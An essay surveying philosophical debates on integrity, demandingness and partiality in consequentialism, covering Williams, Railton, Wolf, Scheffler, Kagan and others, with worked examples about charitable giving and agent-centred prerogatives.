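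*On the Wrong Track*, an article on the psychology of moral judgement, suggests that Williams's point about Jim was that the choice should be agonising. It notes that most healthy people do find such choices difficult, unlike some patients with brain damage. It also cites studies linking decisions to sacrifice one person for several with guilt and with strong bodily reactions afterwards. This is good evidence that Jim would suffer whichever way he chose, but weaker evidence against utilitarianism. A father may find it very hard to hold down his screaming child for an injection and still have no doubt that he should. A utilitarian can say the same about Jim. Williams needs the further claim that Jim's reluctance is a reason he has to weigh, even if other reasons outweigh it.

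A second reading treats the objection as a form of the demandingness objection. As *Consequentialism, Integrity, and Ordinary Morality* describes this reading, consequentialism might always compel people to abandon their projects, however deeply committed to them they are, and no true theory could require that. Samuel Scheffler read Williams in roughly this way, and his agent-centred prerogative is a response to this problem.

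The reading fits someone who must give up a life in music to earn money for famine relief, but it fits George less well. Apart from his convictions, taking the job would leave him and his family better off. He also believes that taking the job is wrong, whereas a permission to give his own projects extra weight would let him either refuse or accept. To show that George is right, a theory needs a constraint against taking part. Thomas Hurka, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore thinks the case is largely, but not only, about demandingness. He adds that the demandingness objection doesn't depend on people having commitments, since a theory can seem too demanding merely because it forbids them to relax.

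An appeal to integrity may even make morality more demanding. Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, argues that any conception of integrity worth valuing commits us, as the world now is, to extremely demanding obligations, and that this holds even on Williams's own view of what we owe. Any plausible theory requires people to set their commitments aside in emergencies, and global poverty makes emergencies common. In reply, *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness* uses an account of moral reasons drawn from virtue ethics to resist the step from duties of immediate rescue to a very demanding general duty to humanity. This is again the dispute over whether donating is like rescuing a child from a pond. If donations are less urgent than rescues but still not optional, a milder form of Ashford's conclusion holds, and a person who would be ashamed to walk past the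 pond can't easily cite her integrity as a reason for giving nothing.

On the third, psychological reading, nobody who really accepts the theory can be committed to anything else. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes, explains the problem through ordinary commitments such as wanting to give good lectures. Being committed to something means it's important to you, so if you thought your commitments were no more important than anyone else's, you wouldn't really have them. Utilitarians value people getting what they want, but they therefore ask people to think in a way that would prevent them from wanting it seriously.

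This argument is powerful against a utilitarian who calculates all the time, but it proves less than it seems to. Someone can be committed to a thing and still be willing to give it up in some circumstances. A violinist devoted to her quartet would miss a concert to save a life, and nobody would doubt her devotion. We would begin to doubt it if she missed concerts whenever a stranger stood to gain slightly more than the quartet and its audience would lose. So the conflict comes from how readily the theory requires her to set her commitment aside, and in the actual world she would have to do so very often.

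Consequentialists can also reply that the theory needn't be George's decision procedure, and that he might do best to be someone who never considers working on weapons. Williams answers in his later essay that ways of thinking take up room in a person's mind, and that nobody can be wholeheartedly generous or affectionate while also reliably doing whatever the theory requires. Suppose that it's good for George to have his disposition, and that anyone with it would refuse the job. Williams asks what the utilitarian adds by saying that the refusal was wrong. Calling it wrong can't mean that George should have thought harder, since he thought as someone with that disposition does, and it can't mean that parents should bring up children to choose differently.

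The word still has some content, however. Imagine a woman so honest that she can't lie even to secret police who ask where her neighbour is hiding. Her friends may be glad that she is so honest in general and still believe that lying was the right thing to do that day. They mean that another act was open to her and that a man would have lived if she had done it. The utilitarian can say something similar about George. But then he has to want people to give the wrong answer, on certain occasions, when they ask themselves what is right. Williams thinks this puts the theory under great strain. It isn't a contradiction, though, and any view that values settled habits of character may have to accept something like it. (The same reply appears in discussions of whether a utilitarian can love one person more than others.)

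In *The Meaning of Integrity*, a master's thesis at McMaster University, Marshall (2025) offers a fourth reading. He argues that Williams worries about people being cut off from their own ethical judgements, rather than from their desires. On this account, commitments are judgements about right and wrong, and they give a person genuine reasons. Accepting an impartial theory is one commitment among others, and it has no authority to cancel the rest. So it's rational for Jim to have misgivings about shooting, even if he should shoot.

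This explains more of the text than the other readings, including George's belief that the work is wrong and Williams's agreement with the utilitarian about Jim. But it doesn't fit Williams's list well, because a commitment to one's own genius or to the pursuit of danger doesn't look much like an ethical judgement. Williams probably meant to protect more than people's moral convictions. The broader the list, however, the harder it is to see why every commitment on it should justify refusing the claims of people in need.

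### Mistaken and costly commitments

Even deep commitments can be bad. A man might build his life around a family feud, and feel cut off from his deepest convictions if he had to make peace. That wouldn't be a good reason to continue the feud. The Pomona notes report the utilitarian's view that George should ask whether his commitment is worth having, and that only the utilitarian principle can answer that question. The utilitarian is right that George should ask it, because the depth of a commitment shows how much it matters to the person who has it but doesn't show whether he should act on it.

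The second half assumes what is in dispute. We can condemn the feud because it harms innocent people, without first adding up everyone's welfare. George's commitment also looks quite different from the feud. He refuses to help make weapons that kill people horribly, and if everyone shared his commitment there would be no such weapons. But not everyone does, and in this case acting on the commitment may bring the weapons sooner.

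Other utilitarians suggest counting integrity as one of the goods at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the job would bring George's family 40 units of welfare and that slowing the research would spare future victims 100. George would lose 60 from doing work he hates, and he would give up years of campaigning against the weapons that would have done 30 units of good. Taking the job would still be better by 50. If the rival were only a little keener than George, slowing the research might be worth only 20, and refusing would be better by 30. Utilitarians therefore needn't say that George should always take the job.

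One of Williams's two answers is that a strict utilitarian shouldn't count George's distress at all. George feels bad because he thinks he has done wrong, and if the other consequences favour taking the job, the utilitarian must think he is mistaken. Williams compares this to a society in which a prejudiced majority can't bear the presence of a small, harmless minority. If the majority's discomfort counts, it could justify removing the minority. Utilitarians might avoid that result by ignoring any distress that rests on views they regard as irrational, but then they would have to ignore George's too.

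The comparison is troubling for utilitarians, but it would be odd to ignore irrational distress entirely. A passenger who is terrified on a safe flight is being irrational, but a kind stewardess will still hold her hand. Utilitarians can count such distress while trying to reduce it, but they then need some other reason not to let prejudice count against the minority.

His better answer is that even when the utilitarian calculation favours refusing, it does so because George would be unhappy or less useful in the job, whereas George refuses because he thinks the work is wrong. George sees his revulsion as a sign that it is wrong, and would be puzzled to learn that the revulsion itself was the reason. Giving his integrity more weight in the calculation can change the verdict, but the utilitarian's reason for refusing would still differ from George's.

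### Clean hands

If George can't justify his refusal by its results, he may seem to care more about keeping himself pure than about the people the weapons will kill. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover described this in 1975 as a possessive attitude to one's own virtue. Others call it narcissism or squeamishness.

Williams's later essay is mainly a reply to this charge, which he calls moral self-indulgence. He takes it to be a claim about motive, and distinguishes caring about something from caring about oneself as a person who cares about it. A generous man thinks about what someone needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys expressing it. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too, as when a man abandons a dependant for the sake of the general welfare, mainly because he likes to see himself as a virtuous utilitarian.

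On this account, George is self-indulgent only if his thoughts are chiefly about himself. Williams thinks that integrity needn't involve such thoughts, because it isn't a motive or even, strictly, a virtue. People who have it act from the things they care about most, and they think about those things. George can refuse because he is thinking of what nerve gas does to people. Williams says something similar about the thought "not through me", the resolve that if evil is to happen, one won't be the person who does it. The words mention the speaker, but they don't reveal his motive. He may fear being tainted, be too proud to be pushed around, or simply have a good moral reason not to do the thing.

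This succeeds as a defence of George's character, but it leaves open whether he is right to refuse, since people with admirable motives can make terrible choices. Williams observes that a man who makes a great sacrifice himself is less open to the charge of self-indulgence. George suffers by staying unemployed, but so do his wife and children, and so will anyone harmed by weapons that the rival finishes sooner. They may believe that his motives are entirely good and still ask why keeping himself out of the work should matter more than what happens to them.

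Williams accepts that this question has force in Jim's case. If Jim refuses, he says, the relatives of the dead can truly tell him that he could have prevented the deaths. Williams doesn't work out why the point is weaker against George, but he suggests two things to consider. The first is how far an objection to killing people is just an objection to their being killed. The captive Jim shoots would have died anyway, so refusing to shoot him would protect nobody. The second is whether the people at risk are real and present, like the twenty in the square, or distant and hypothetical, like the victims of a weapon that nobody has yet invented.

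The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with Singer's case against discounting people for being far away. If it means that the harm in George's case is less certain, an impartial theory already allows for that. If it means that future victims matter less because George will never see them, that is a poor excuse. The first suggestion supports George better. Jim's shot would be a single act, done at the captives' own request, that leaves nobody worse off than a refusal would. George would spend years contributing to weapons meant for people who have made no such request, and he still has a reason to refuse even though someone else is willing to do the work. Williams doesn't say how many lives George's refusal would have to cost before he ought to accept anyway.

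## Juan and Linda

Williams doubted that anyone could be wholehearted about a person or a cause while reliably doing whatever maximising consequentialism requires. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, accepted much of this but argued that it is no objection to the theory. His example is a married couple, Juan and Linda, who live apart and normally see each other every other week. One week Linda seems depressed and harried, so Juan decides to make an extra trip to see her. If he stayed at home, he could send the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that the well would do more good, even after counting Linda's low spirits, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. Juan knows this and could stay at home and donate the fare if he tried, but he goes to see Linda.

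Railton accepts that Juan does the wrong thing. But he thinks Juan may have the character a consequentialist should want him to have. If Juan were the kind of person who would have written the cheque, he would have been less devoted to Linda, and he might also have become more cynical and self-centred and done less good over his life.

### Two model husbands

Railton contrasts Juan with John, who also looks after his wife, Anne, extremely well. When a friend admires this, John explains that people should help when they are in a specially good position to, that he knows what Anne needs better than anyone else, and that life would be awful if people didn't take special care of those they love. Anne could reasonably be hurt by this, though it may all be true, because she might have hoped he did it at least partly for her sake.

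Juan answers the same compliment with "I love Linda. I even like her." When his friend asks about all the needier people he could help, Juan says that the world is better for having marriages like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was neediest. He thinks people who try to save the world by themselves burn out, though he accepts that he can't always put his family first. So Juan has considered whether his marriage is morally defensible, and he would try to live differently if he decided it wasn't, but that isn't his reason for looking after Linda.

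Railton uses this contrast to separate two views. According to subjective consequentialism, whenever you face a choice, you should try to work out which act would do the most good, and then do it. Objective consequentialism is only a standard for which acts are right, and it leaves open how you should choose. A *sophisticated consequentialist* is committed to living the life that does the most good, but not to any particular way of making decisions, so he stops calculating when it would lead him to do less good.

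Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A coach tells him to concentrate on the play itself, and he comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake and wins more often. He can admit to himself that he still wants to win.

Juan's case goes further, because he has already done the calculation and acts against it. Sidgwick thought a utilitarian must always condemn this. Railton agrees that the act is wrong but denies that the utilitarian must condemn the character behind it. He thinks devotion is like a trained habit of acting fast in emergencies. Someone with that habit will do better on the whole, though he will occasionally do worse than if he had stopped to think, because nobody can train himself to be quick on exactly the right occasions.

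### Rules a person will keep

Philosophers call views like Railton's, which judge a decision procedure by its results, indirect or two-level consequentialism. R. M. Hare and Derek Parfit defended versions of it in the 1980s. Hare distinguished between the simple principles people rely on day to day and the critical thinking they use to choose and correct those principles.

Sidgwick gave one reason to expect the best procedure to favour family and friends, namely that people know far better how to help them than how to help distant strangers. This is also John's reason for looking after Anne. It gives Juan some reason to visit Linda, since he can tell that something is wrong with her, but it can't make the visit right, because he knows that the well would do more good.

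The other main reason is that people don't follow rules that are too demanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone will do better with a weaker duty that she acts on than with a stronger one that she ignores. Suppose a woman has $60,000 a year after tax and is choosing how strict a rule about giving to adopt. In years when she breaks the rule, she gives nothing. The chances of her keeping each rule are invented.

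| Rule | Gift if she keeps it | Chance of keeping it in a given year | Average gift per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 10 per cent | $6,000 | 95 per cent | $5,700 |
| Give 30 per cent | $18,000 | 60 per cent | $10,800 |
| Give 60 per cent | $36,000 | 10 per cent | $3,600 |

The strictest rule does the least good, so she has a consequentialist reason not to adopt it. The mildest rule isn't the best one either. Under it she gives on average $5,100 a year less than under the 30 per cent rule, which is nearly enough to save a life at GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 for bed nets. If most well-off people gave generously and the cheapest ways of saving lives had run out, the extra $5,100 would do much less good, and the strain of the 30 per cent rule might not be worth it. Because few people give much, the two-level argument is still very demanding for her. She may also find that giving 30 per cent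 gets easier with practice, like the tennis player's new way of playing, and then she should consider a stricter rule.

Railton accepts that his theory is demanding, and says that how demanding it is depends, as it arguably should, on how bad the world is, how other people act and what institutions exist. Without organised disaster relief, people across a country might have to drop what they were doing when a disaster struck. If the state provided good relief, untrained volunteers would mostly get in the way. He concludes that consequentialists should mainly support better social arrangements instead of setting out individually to save the world. This is sensible advice, but campaigning also takes time and money, and the village still needs a well in the meantime.

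### How much the marriage can justify

Railton's defence of the extra trip depends on Juan being unable to have a character that would do more good. He says only that this may be so. It isn't obvious, because many couples who can't afford extra trips phone each other instead and are no less devoted. It seems quite possible that Juan could love Linda but save unscheduled visits for emergencies, which would let him pay for more wells.

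The ordinary visits need defending too. If the fare is $600, twenty-six visits a year cost $15,600, which could save nearly three lives at the same price per life. Juan's defence is that people who are good at making things better usually do it as part of a life that doesn't make them miserable. This is plausible, but only someone who already does a lot of good can use it. If Juan gives almost nothing and spends his free time on himself, he can't say that his marriage sustains his efforts for others.

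Even if Juan has the best character he could have, the visit remains wrong, and many people will find that hard to believe. Railton replies that calling an act wrong means only that it wasn't the best one available, and that it may still have a lot of merit. He also suggests that people who think the visit is right may be reacting to the sort of man who would stay at home, who seems too distant or righteous to be likeable. This probably explains part of the reaction. But if Juan longed to go, and stayed at home in tears because he couldn't stop thinking about the village, he would no longer seem distant. Most people would still say he had been free to go, which suggests they are judging the act as well as the man.

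### One thought too many

In a 1976 essay, Williams imagined a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought that if the man saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits a man to save his wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that his only reason would be that she is his wife.

John plainly has the extra thought. Juan doesn't have it when he buys his ticket, but it still plays a role in his life, since he would change how he lives if he came to think his marriage indefensible. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* that Railton's solution fails for this reason. Whether a relationship is a friendship depends partly on the conditions that govern it, so changing Juan's motives isn't enough. A salesman may enjoy a customer's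 company, but they aren't friends if he would stop calling as soon as she stopped ordering.

Railton answers that nearly all commitments depend on something. A person can love both her husband and her child for their own sakes, although at most one can come first when the two conflict. He adds that people often love each other partly for their moral character, so Linda needn't be sad to learn that Juan's devotion has moral limits.

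This depends on what the limits are. Linda could easily accept a husband who would leave her if she took up armed robbery, but less easily one who would leave on learning that single men do more good. Juan's commitment to the life that does the most good seems to make him the second kind of husband as well, if the evidence were strong enough. By then he might be too devoted to leave, and Railton would say that staying was wrong but that his devotion had been worth having. Railton's view is consistent, and probably truer to how people love each other than John's is. But it means Juan knows that his marriage could conflict with his moral theory.

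*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter in the same online textbook as *The Demandingness Objection*, describes another reply, on which utilitarian motivation can include direct concern for particular individuals. A utilitarian of this kind cares about Linda herself and doesn't see her as a mere source of welfare, so she would have no reason to feel used. But he also cares directly about each of the villagers, and there are more of them, so he still wouldn't visit her.

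### Moral saints

Suppose Juan had written the cheque and then always done the best act available. The American philosopher Susan Wolf doubts that anyone should want to be like that. *Moral Saints* (Wolf, 1982) defines a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and Wolf is glad that neither she nor any of the people she cares about most is one. Someone who spends all his time feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam isn't reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving his backhand. He has to look for the best in people, so he can't really enjoy sarcastic humour. He can't justify the labour that goes into an elaborate duck pâté. Wolf says he will have to be "very, very nice", and she worries that he will also be bland.

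Wolf thinks the saint differs from an Olympic swimmer, who also gives up a great deal. The swimmer gives up other things because she wants to swim even more, whereas the desire to be as good as possible demotes every other desire. If the saint gladly gives up his fishing trip and his stereo whenever morality requires it, Wolf suspects that he never really loved them. If he loves them and always denies himself, she suspects self-hatred or something like a fear of damnation.

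A utilitarian can reply that novels and oboes make people happy. Wolf agrees, and infers that a utilitarian wouldn't want everyone to be a saint, because a world full of saints would probably be less happy than a more varied one. But she thinks that, as things are, one person would add far less happiness by living a fuller life than by helping the starving. At most, a utilitarian could allow himself a carefully monitored amount of music to keep himself going, and would have to be ready to stop whenever it no longer served the general interest. Wolf thinks people can't care deeply about something on those terms. Someone who loves growing roses loves them because they are beautiful, while the utilitarian values them as a contribution to the general happiness. Borrowing Williams's phrase, Wolf says the utilitarian has "one thought too many".

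Even if Wolf is right, it doesn't follow that people are permitted to live differently, because a person can owe it to others to live an unattractive life. A surgeon who operates eighteen hours a day throughout a war will also neglect the oboe and be poor company at dinner, but we wouldn't conclude that she ought to have turned patients away.

Wolf largely accepts this. She says she isn't really criticising utilitarianism, and she thinks it would be absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was morally better than Katharine Hepburn, although she considers it just as good to take Hepburn as a role model. She rejects the assumption that it's always better to be morally better. We can also ask what kinds of lives are good to live, and she thinks the answers give people reasons that are not mere excuses for falling short. This comes close to the less common reading of the demandingness objection, on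 which a person may lack decisive reason to make a sacrifice even if morality requires it. A maximiser could agree and say that Juan's visit was wrong but that he had good reason to go, but they could then no longer assume that showing an act to be wrong settles what to do.

Wolf does disagree with maximisers about supererogatory acts. She argues that even morality gives us reasons to want people to live morally imperfect lives, and concludes that any plausible moral theory must make room for such acts, which maximising consequentialism doesn't. But her conclusion doesn't follow as easily as she suggests, since Railton wants Juan to have a character that sometimes leads him to act wrongly, and still counts those acts as wrong.

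In *Saints*, Adams (1984) objects instead that Wolf has misdescribed real saints, who aren't bland. St Francis was eccentric, many people took offence at Gandhi's truthfulness, and saints more often have an exceptional capacity for joy than a gloomy temperament. These are good counterexamples to the claim that very good people must be dull. They are weaker evidence about maximisers, because St Francis wasn't trying to do whatever would produce the most welfare.

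### People who tried

Larissa MacFarquhar, a *New Yorker* writer, wrote *Strangers Drowning* (2015) about people who live by extreme moral standards. She told Nautilus that she wanted to push back against Wolf's essay because the question couldn't be answered in the abstract. Her subjects aren't bland. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Sue and Hector Badeau had two children and adopted twenty more with special needs, including three with conditions that meant they would die young. Baba Amte founded a leper colony in an Indian jungle and let researchers inject him with the leprosy bacillus.

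But living by their ideals sometimes made life harder for other people. Amte's children grew up at risk from leprosy and panthers, and one son, left on his own without toys, played with scorpions. The reviewer also complains that the subjects' ideas of goodness differ so much (Amte, for instance, was not a utilitarian) that we can't learn from their stories how good to be.

Others in the book reason much more like maximisers. Bookforum reports that one woman wept when her boyfriend bought her a four-dollar candy apple, because the money could have gone towards bed nets. Julia Wise, an American social worker, is the best-documented example. In the World Economic Forum's *Why does extreme altruism make people feel uncomfortable?* (2016), Singer writes that even as a child Wise felt she shouldn't care more about her own wellbeing than about anyone else's. As a young woman she decided it would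 be immoral to have children, because they would take time and money away from better causes. When her father said this didn't sound like a way to be happy, she told him, "My happiness is not the point."

Wise (2013) writes in *Cheerfully* that she had always wanted to be a parent, and that within a few years she was bitter, sick and miserable, and saw the rest of her life as more of an obligation than a joy. She and her husband, Jeff Kaufman, then decided to keep enough money to raise a child. She was immediately excited about the future again, though they did not yet know whether they would have a child. She advises people to test their limits, but to stop when a sacrifice is making them bitter. Her reason is much the same as Railton's. She suspects that she is more useful to the world when she is contented than she would have been as a "broken-down altruist".

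According to The Politic's *Sharing the Future*, Kaufman set aside part of his salary, equal to the estimated cost of raising a child, and told Wise that she could spend it on anything, including holidays, but couldn't donate it. She no longer had to compare a child with the lives that the money could save, and she realised that there was nothing she wanted more. For a strict maximiser, whether Kaufman should have set the money aside depends on whether Wise would otherwise have broken down or given up. According to MacFarquhar, Wise decided that this was her breaking point.

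Nobody can know how much good Wise would have done without children, and MacFarquhar chose her subjects because they were extreme, so we can't tell from her book how often such people burn out. But Wise's experience is good evidence that some sacrifices can make a very committed person miserable. It is also evidence that a demanding life can be sustainable, because the couple have given away around half of their pre-tax income since 2012. The Politic reports gifts of $264,727 in one year and $400,000 in the next, by which time they had three daughters.

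Toby Ord and his wife, the doctor Bernadette Young, had a similar debate. Young had long wanted a child, but for a while she believed that her commitment to doing good ruled it out. They eventually agreed that they could afford one with the money they had not pledged to give. Their fixed pledge let them spend money on a daughter without first asking who needed it more. Under the maximising duty, they would have had to ask that about all their money.

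## Keeping the money for your own project

Railton had to say that Juan's visit to Linda was wrong, even if it came from good character. Many people would say that Juan was free to go, and that someone is also free to keep her money or time for a project of her own. White (2017), in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality*, imagines a middle-class American who already gives generously to good charities. She hates her job, has long wanted to write novels, and has saved enough money to try. But she would do more good if she kept the job and gave away most of her pay.

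Suppose the donor from the pond cases earns $60,000 a year after tax, lives on $20,000 so that she can keep her job, and gives away the other $40,000. She now wants to stop giving and use the money to finish a book. Maximising consequentialism forbids this unless the book would do more good than her donations.

### Scheffler's prerogative

To make room for choices like hers, Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, kept consequentialism's impartial ranking of outcomes and its claim that people may always bring about the best one, but denied that they always have to. He argued that each person may give her own interests more weight, up to a limit, than they have from an impartial point of view. He called this permission an agent-centred prerogative, and he called a theory that adds it to consequentialism, but adds no constraints, a hybrid theory.

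Let M be the extra weight, and suppose the donor would like to do act P. She may do P if, for every act A with a better outcome,

loss to others from P instead of A ≤ M × loss to her from A instead of P.

If M is 1, this is maximising consequentialism. If M were infinite, she could refuse any sacrifice. Scheffler wants a value in between but doesn't say how large M should be.

The prerogative isn't another version of the argument that people do more good when they look after themselves. The donor may write her book even if it leaves her no more useful to anyone. Scheffler also rejects a simpler arrangement in which she does the most good for half of her time and whatever she likes for the other half. That would split her into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and nothing would stop the egoist from hurting people. (His own version turned out to have a similar problem.)

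Scheffler bases the prerogative on what he calls the independence of the personal point of view, and this reason doesn't depend on whether Williams was right about George the chemist. The donor cares about her book because it's hers. An impartial observer would count only what finishing it would add to her welfare, but she cares about it beyond that. Scheffler thinks that having such a point of view is part of being a person, and that a moral theory can reasonably reflect this by letting people act on it.

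A consequentialist can accept this fact about people but respond to it differently. On their view, if abandoning a project is a hardship, we should count the hardship and try to ensure that as many people as possible succeed in their projects. The donor's $40,000 might let several people start a business or stay at school, and they have points of view too. Scheffler thinks this response is also reasonable. He claims only that the prerogative has a rationale at least as good, and that consequentialists therefore need an argument for leaving it out.

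### What a weight of ten allows

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a weight of ten as its example. On the same assumptions about welfare and income as in the pond cases, when the donor has *y* dollars left, the next dollar is worth *y*/1,000 times as much to a recipient as to her. With a weight of M, she may keep that dollar once this ratio is no more than M, which happens when her income has fallen to $1,000 × M. The maximising duty sets M at 1, so she must keep giving until she has about $1,000. With a weight of ten, she may stop at $10,000.

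The formula compares what she wants to do with every better alternative. Suppose she wants to stop at $30,000. If her only alternative were to go down to $1,000, she could stop, because stopping would deprive others of 29 units but spare her a loss of 3.4, which counts as 34. But she could also go down to $10,000. Compared with that, stopping at $30,000 deprives others of 20 units and spares her a loss of only 1.1, which counts as 11, so she has to keep giving.

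A weight of ten would let her stop giving once she was down to $10,000. She already keeps $20,000 for the sake of her job, so the weight gives her no extra money for ordinary spending such as concerts.

It gives more support to writing the book. Suppose a writers' residence would house and feed her for a year at her present standard of living. If she goes, others lose the 40 units that her $40,000 would have produced, so she may go if the book is worth at least 4 units to her. In a single year, 4 units is the difference between living on $1,100 and living on $60,000. But the satisfaction of having written a book can last, and 4 units spread over forty years is a tenth of a unit a year, about what she would get from a 10 per cent rise in income. Someone who has wanted to write since childhood might well think the book was worth that.

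The answer changes if her money would save lives. Suppose that $4,500 saves a child, and that a child's life is worth 100 units on the same scale (an invented figure). Her $40,000 would then produce nearly 900 units, and with a weight of ten she could write the book only if it were worth almost 90 units to her. If it were worth 4, the weight would have to be more than 220.

### The rich uncle

Large weights also seem to permit harming people for personal gain. Kagan's *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984) points out that the prerogative depends only on how much other people lose, not on whether the agent causes the loss or merely fails to prevent it. So it would apparently be permissible "to kill my rich uncle in order to inherit $10,000". Most of us believe that we needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, and Kagan argues that choosing a smaller weight doesn't help, because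 any weight large enough to let us keep the money would also let us kill the uncle.

Consider someone who has $60,000 a year and must decide only whether to pay $10,000 to save a stranger and whether to kill her uncle to inherit $10,000. Paying would reduce her wellbeing by 0.18 units. If the stranger's life is worth 100 units, she may refuse only if the weight on her own interests is about 550 or more. Inheriting would raise her wellbeing by 0.15 units, which counts as 85 at a weight of 550. She may therefore kill her uncle if he is old and his death would mean a loss of 50 units to him and everyone else combined. If he is young and his life is also worth 100 units, she may not kill him, but only because gaining $10,000 is worth slightly less to her than losing it. If the legacy were $12,000, she could kill him too. With a weight of ten, she may not kill her uncle in either case, but she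 must pay to save the stranger.

The theory seems to either permit too much or demand too much. If it let someone give her own interests more than twice the weight of a stranger's, it would also let her kill two strangers to save herself, which maximising consequentialism forbids.

In a 1992 essay Scheffler replied that a murderer who gains $10,000 also suffers horror, remorse, the risk of prison and the loss of people who loved her. Killing her uncle would usually leave her worse off, in which case a permission to favour her own interests gives her no excuse. This is true of most people, but not of a man who feels no remorse and won't be caught. Scheffler sees that his theory then seems to reward psychopathy. He adds that a world in which people routinely killed for their projects would be catastrophic, while a world in which they mostly don't spend large sums on strangers is merely far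 from ideal. But he admits that no single murder has those effects, and the prerogative as he first described it applies to single acts.

### Keeping harm out

Common-sense morality protects the uncle with a constraint against killing, and the simplest repair is to add one to the theory. Scheffler deliberately left constraints out because he couldn't find a good reason for them. A constraint forbids killing one person even to prevent two other killings, and it's hard to explain why someone who objects to killing should be forbidden to reduce the number of killings. If we add constraints because the prerogative has shocking results without them, we are again relying on their appeal, which he never doubted, without giving the justification he wanted.

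Adding a constraint also raises a question. If the cost to the donor can outweigh her duty to save a life, why can't it outweigh her duty not to kill? One answer is that it can, but that the duty not to kill is much stronger. Suppose that someone may kill an innocent person only if this saves at least 100 strangers, and that her own life counts as ten. Then she may not kill just to save herself, but she may kill to save herself and 90 strangers. The encyclopedia calls this view consistent but notes that many people will reject it, because they think the killer's own benefit should not affect whether a killing is permissible.

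They could hold instead that the agent's losses never count against constraints, but then they need to explain why such losses count against the duty to help. Some philosophers let losses count against some constraints and not others. In one of their examples, somebody has thrown a fat man off a cliff and he is about to crush you. Many people think that you may vaporise him with a ray gun, although he has done nothing wrong, but that you may not throw a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save yourself from it. This view fits those judgements, but it leaves even more to explain.

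Scheffler's own repair is a no-harm version of the permission, in which the donor may favour her own interests when this means failing to help, but may not harm anyone unless doing so has the best outcome. He proposed this version in his 1977 doctoral dissertation but dropped it from the book. He had come to think that any reason against harming people for one's own gain would also be a reason against harming them for the greater good, which would bring constraints back. By 1992 he had changed his mind. He suggested that rules against harming are easier to teach, learn and obey than rules that require people to help, and that this is a good reason not to extend the permission to harming. But it's no reason to forbid a harm that would do the most good.

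This is coherent, but it can still permit killing the uncle. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life, his $10,000 would pay for bed nets that save nearly two children. If nobody found out and nothing else changed, killing him and giving the money away could be part of the best thing the donor could do. The no-harm version would then let her kill him to buy nets, though not to finance her book. Anyone who finds this intolerable needs a constraint that forbids such killing even when it would have the best outcome, and then has to answer Scheffler's question about what justifies it.

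### A reason that only permits

Even where nobody would do any harm, it is hard to say how the donor's interests weigh against the duty to help. She seems to have a strong reason to finish her book, which competes with her reason to give. Thomas Nagel had argued along these lines that someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a reason to practise that other people don't share. Kagan objected that if such a reason outweighs the reason to help others, then the pianist ought to practise, and it's hard to see how she could be free to help others instead. David Heyd had claimed that the two sorts of reason can't be compared in strength. This explains why the donor may choose either, but it also leaves her free not to save a life when doing so would take almost no sacrifice.

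In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan made the objection to comparable reasons more precise. If the donor's reason to promote her own good is exactly ten times as strong as her reason to promote everyone's, she has a free choice only when others would gain exactly ten times what she would lose. At any other ratio, one reason is stronger and she must act on it. A permission with the same weight does not limit her free choice to that one ratio.

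| Others' gain for each unit she gives up | If her own interest gives a reason that requires | If it gives only a permission |
|---|---|---|
| 9 units | She must not give | She may do either |
| 10 units | She may do either | She may do either |
| 11 units | She must give | She must give |

Suppose a generous donor has already come down to $10,000 and wants to give another $1,000. With a weight of ten on her own interests, her loss counts as 1.05 units, while the recipients would gain 1 unit. If her interests can require her to keep the money, and not only permit it, she would be wrong to give it. Hardly anyone would call such an unusually kind gift wrong.

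Derek Parfit tried to avoid this result by saying that the two reasons have no precise strengths, so neither is stronger over a wide range of cases. In 2012, Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert questioned whether precise strengths would rule out such free choices. They proposed that the duty to help is weighed against a permission, not a duty, to promote one's own good, and that permissions can have weights just as duties do. A permission can outweigh a duty without creating an opposite duty, so the donor may either write or give.

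They also think there is an opposite permission, to give one's own good somewhat less weight than other people's. Most of us would let someone give nine units of good to another person instead of keeping ten for herself, although this makes the total smaller. Scheffler's reason for the prerogative doesn't explain this, since a person's own point of view usually makes her care more about her own good. With both permissions, a person may depart from strict impartiality in either direction, within limits that depend on who would benefit. In the encyclopedia's example, the donor may prefer one unit for herself to as many as ten for a stranger, but if her duty to her child is five times as strong, she may prefer it to only two for her child. She may also sacrifice more for her child than for a stranger.

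The main drawback is that permissions never require her to look after herself. If she burns the finished manuscript on a whim, the only objection on this view is that she has a duty to promote welfare, which would apply equally if she burned somebody else's. Many people would say that she had a reason of her own not to burn it, and that she was foolish rather than immoral.

### Whole lives

Douglas Portmore does without such permissions by applying reasons to whole courses of life before single acts. He thinks moral and self-interested reasons weigh about equally over a life, so a reasonable life balances them. An act is reasonable if it belongs to some balanced life the person could still lead. The donor could write this year and give next year, or do the reverse. Both plans are balanced, so she may start with either.

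The obvious risk is that she will put off giving every year. Portmore addresses this with a separate duty to make the good of others one of one's important ends, which people must fulfil in the life they actually lead. The encyclopedia calls this awkward, since the rest of his theory depends on lives that people could lead. His view also makes it irrational to die to save two strangers, which he accepts. And it makes a life of constant giving unreasonable as a whole, although nearly every gift in it would be reasonable. Portmore's theory works best for someone who wants to do some writing and some good, and wants to know whether the order matters.

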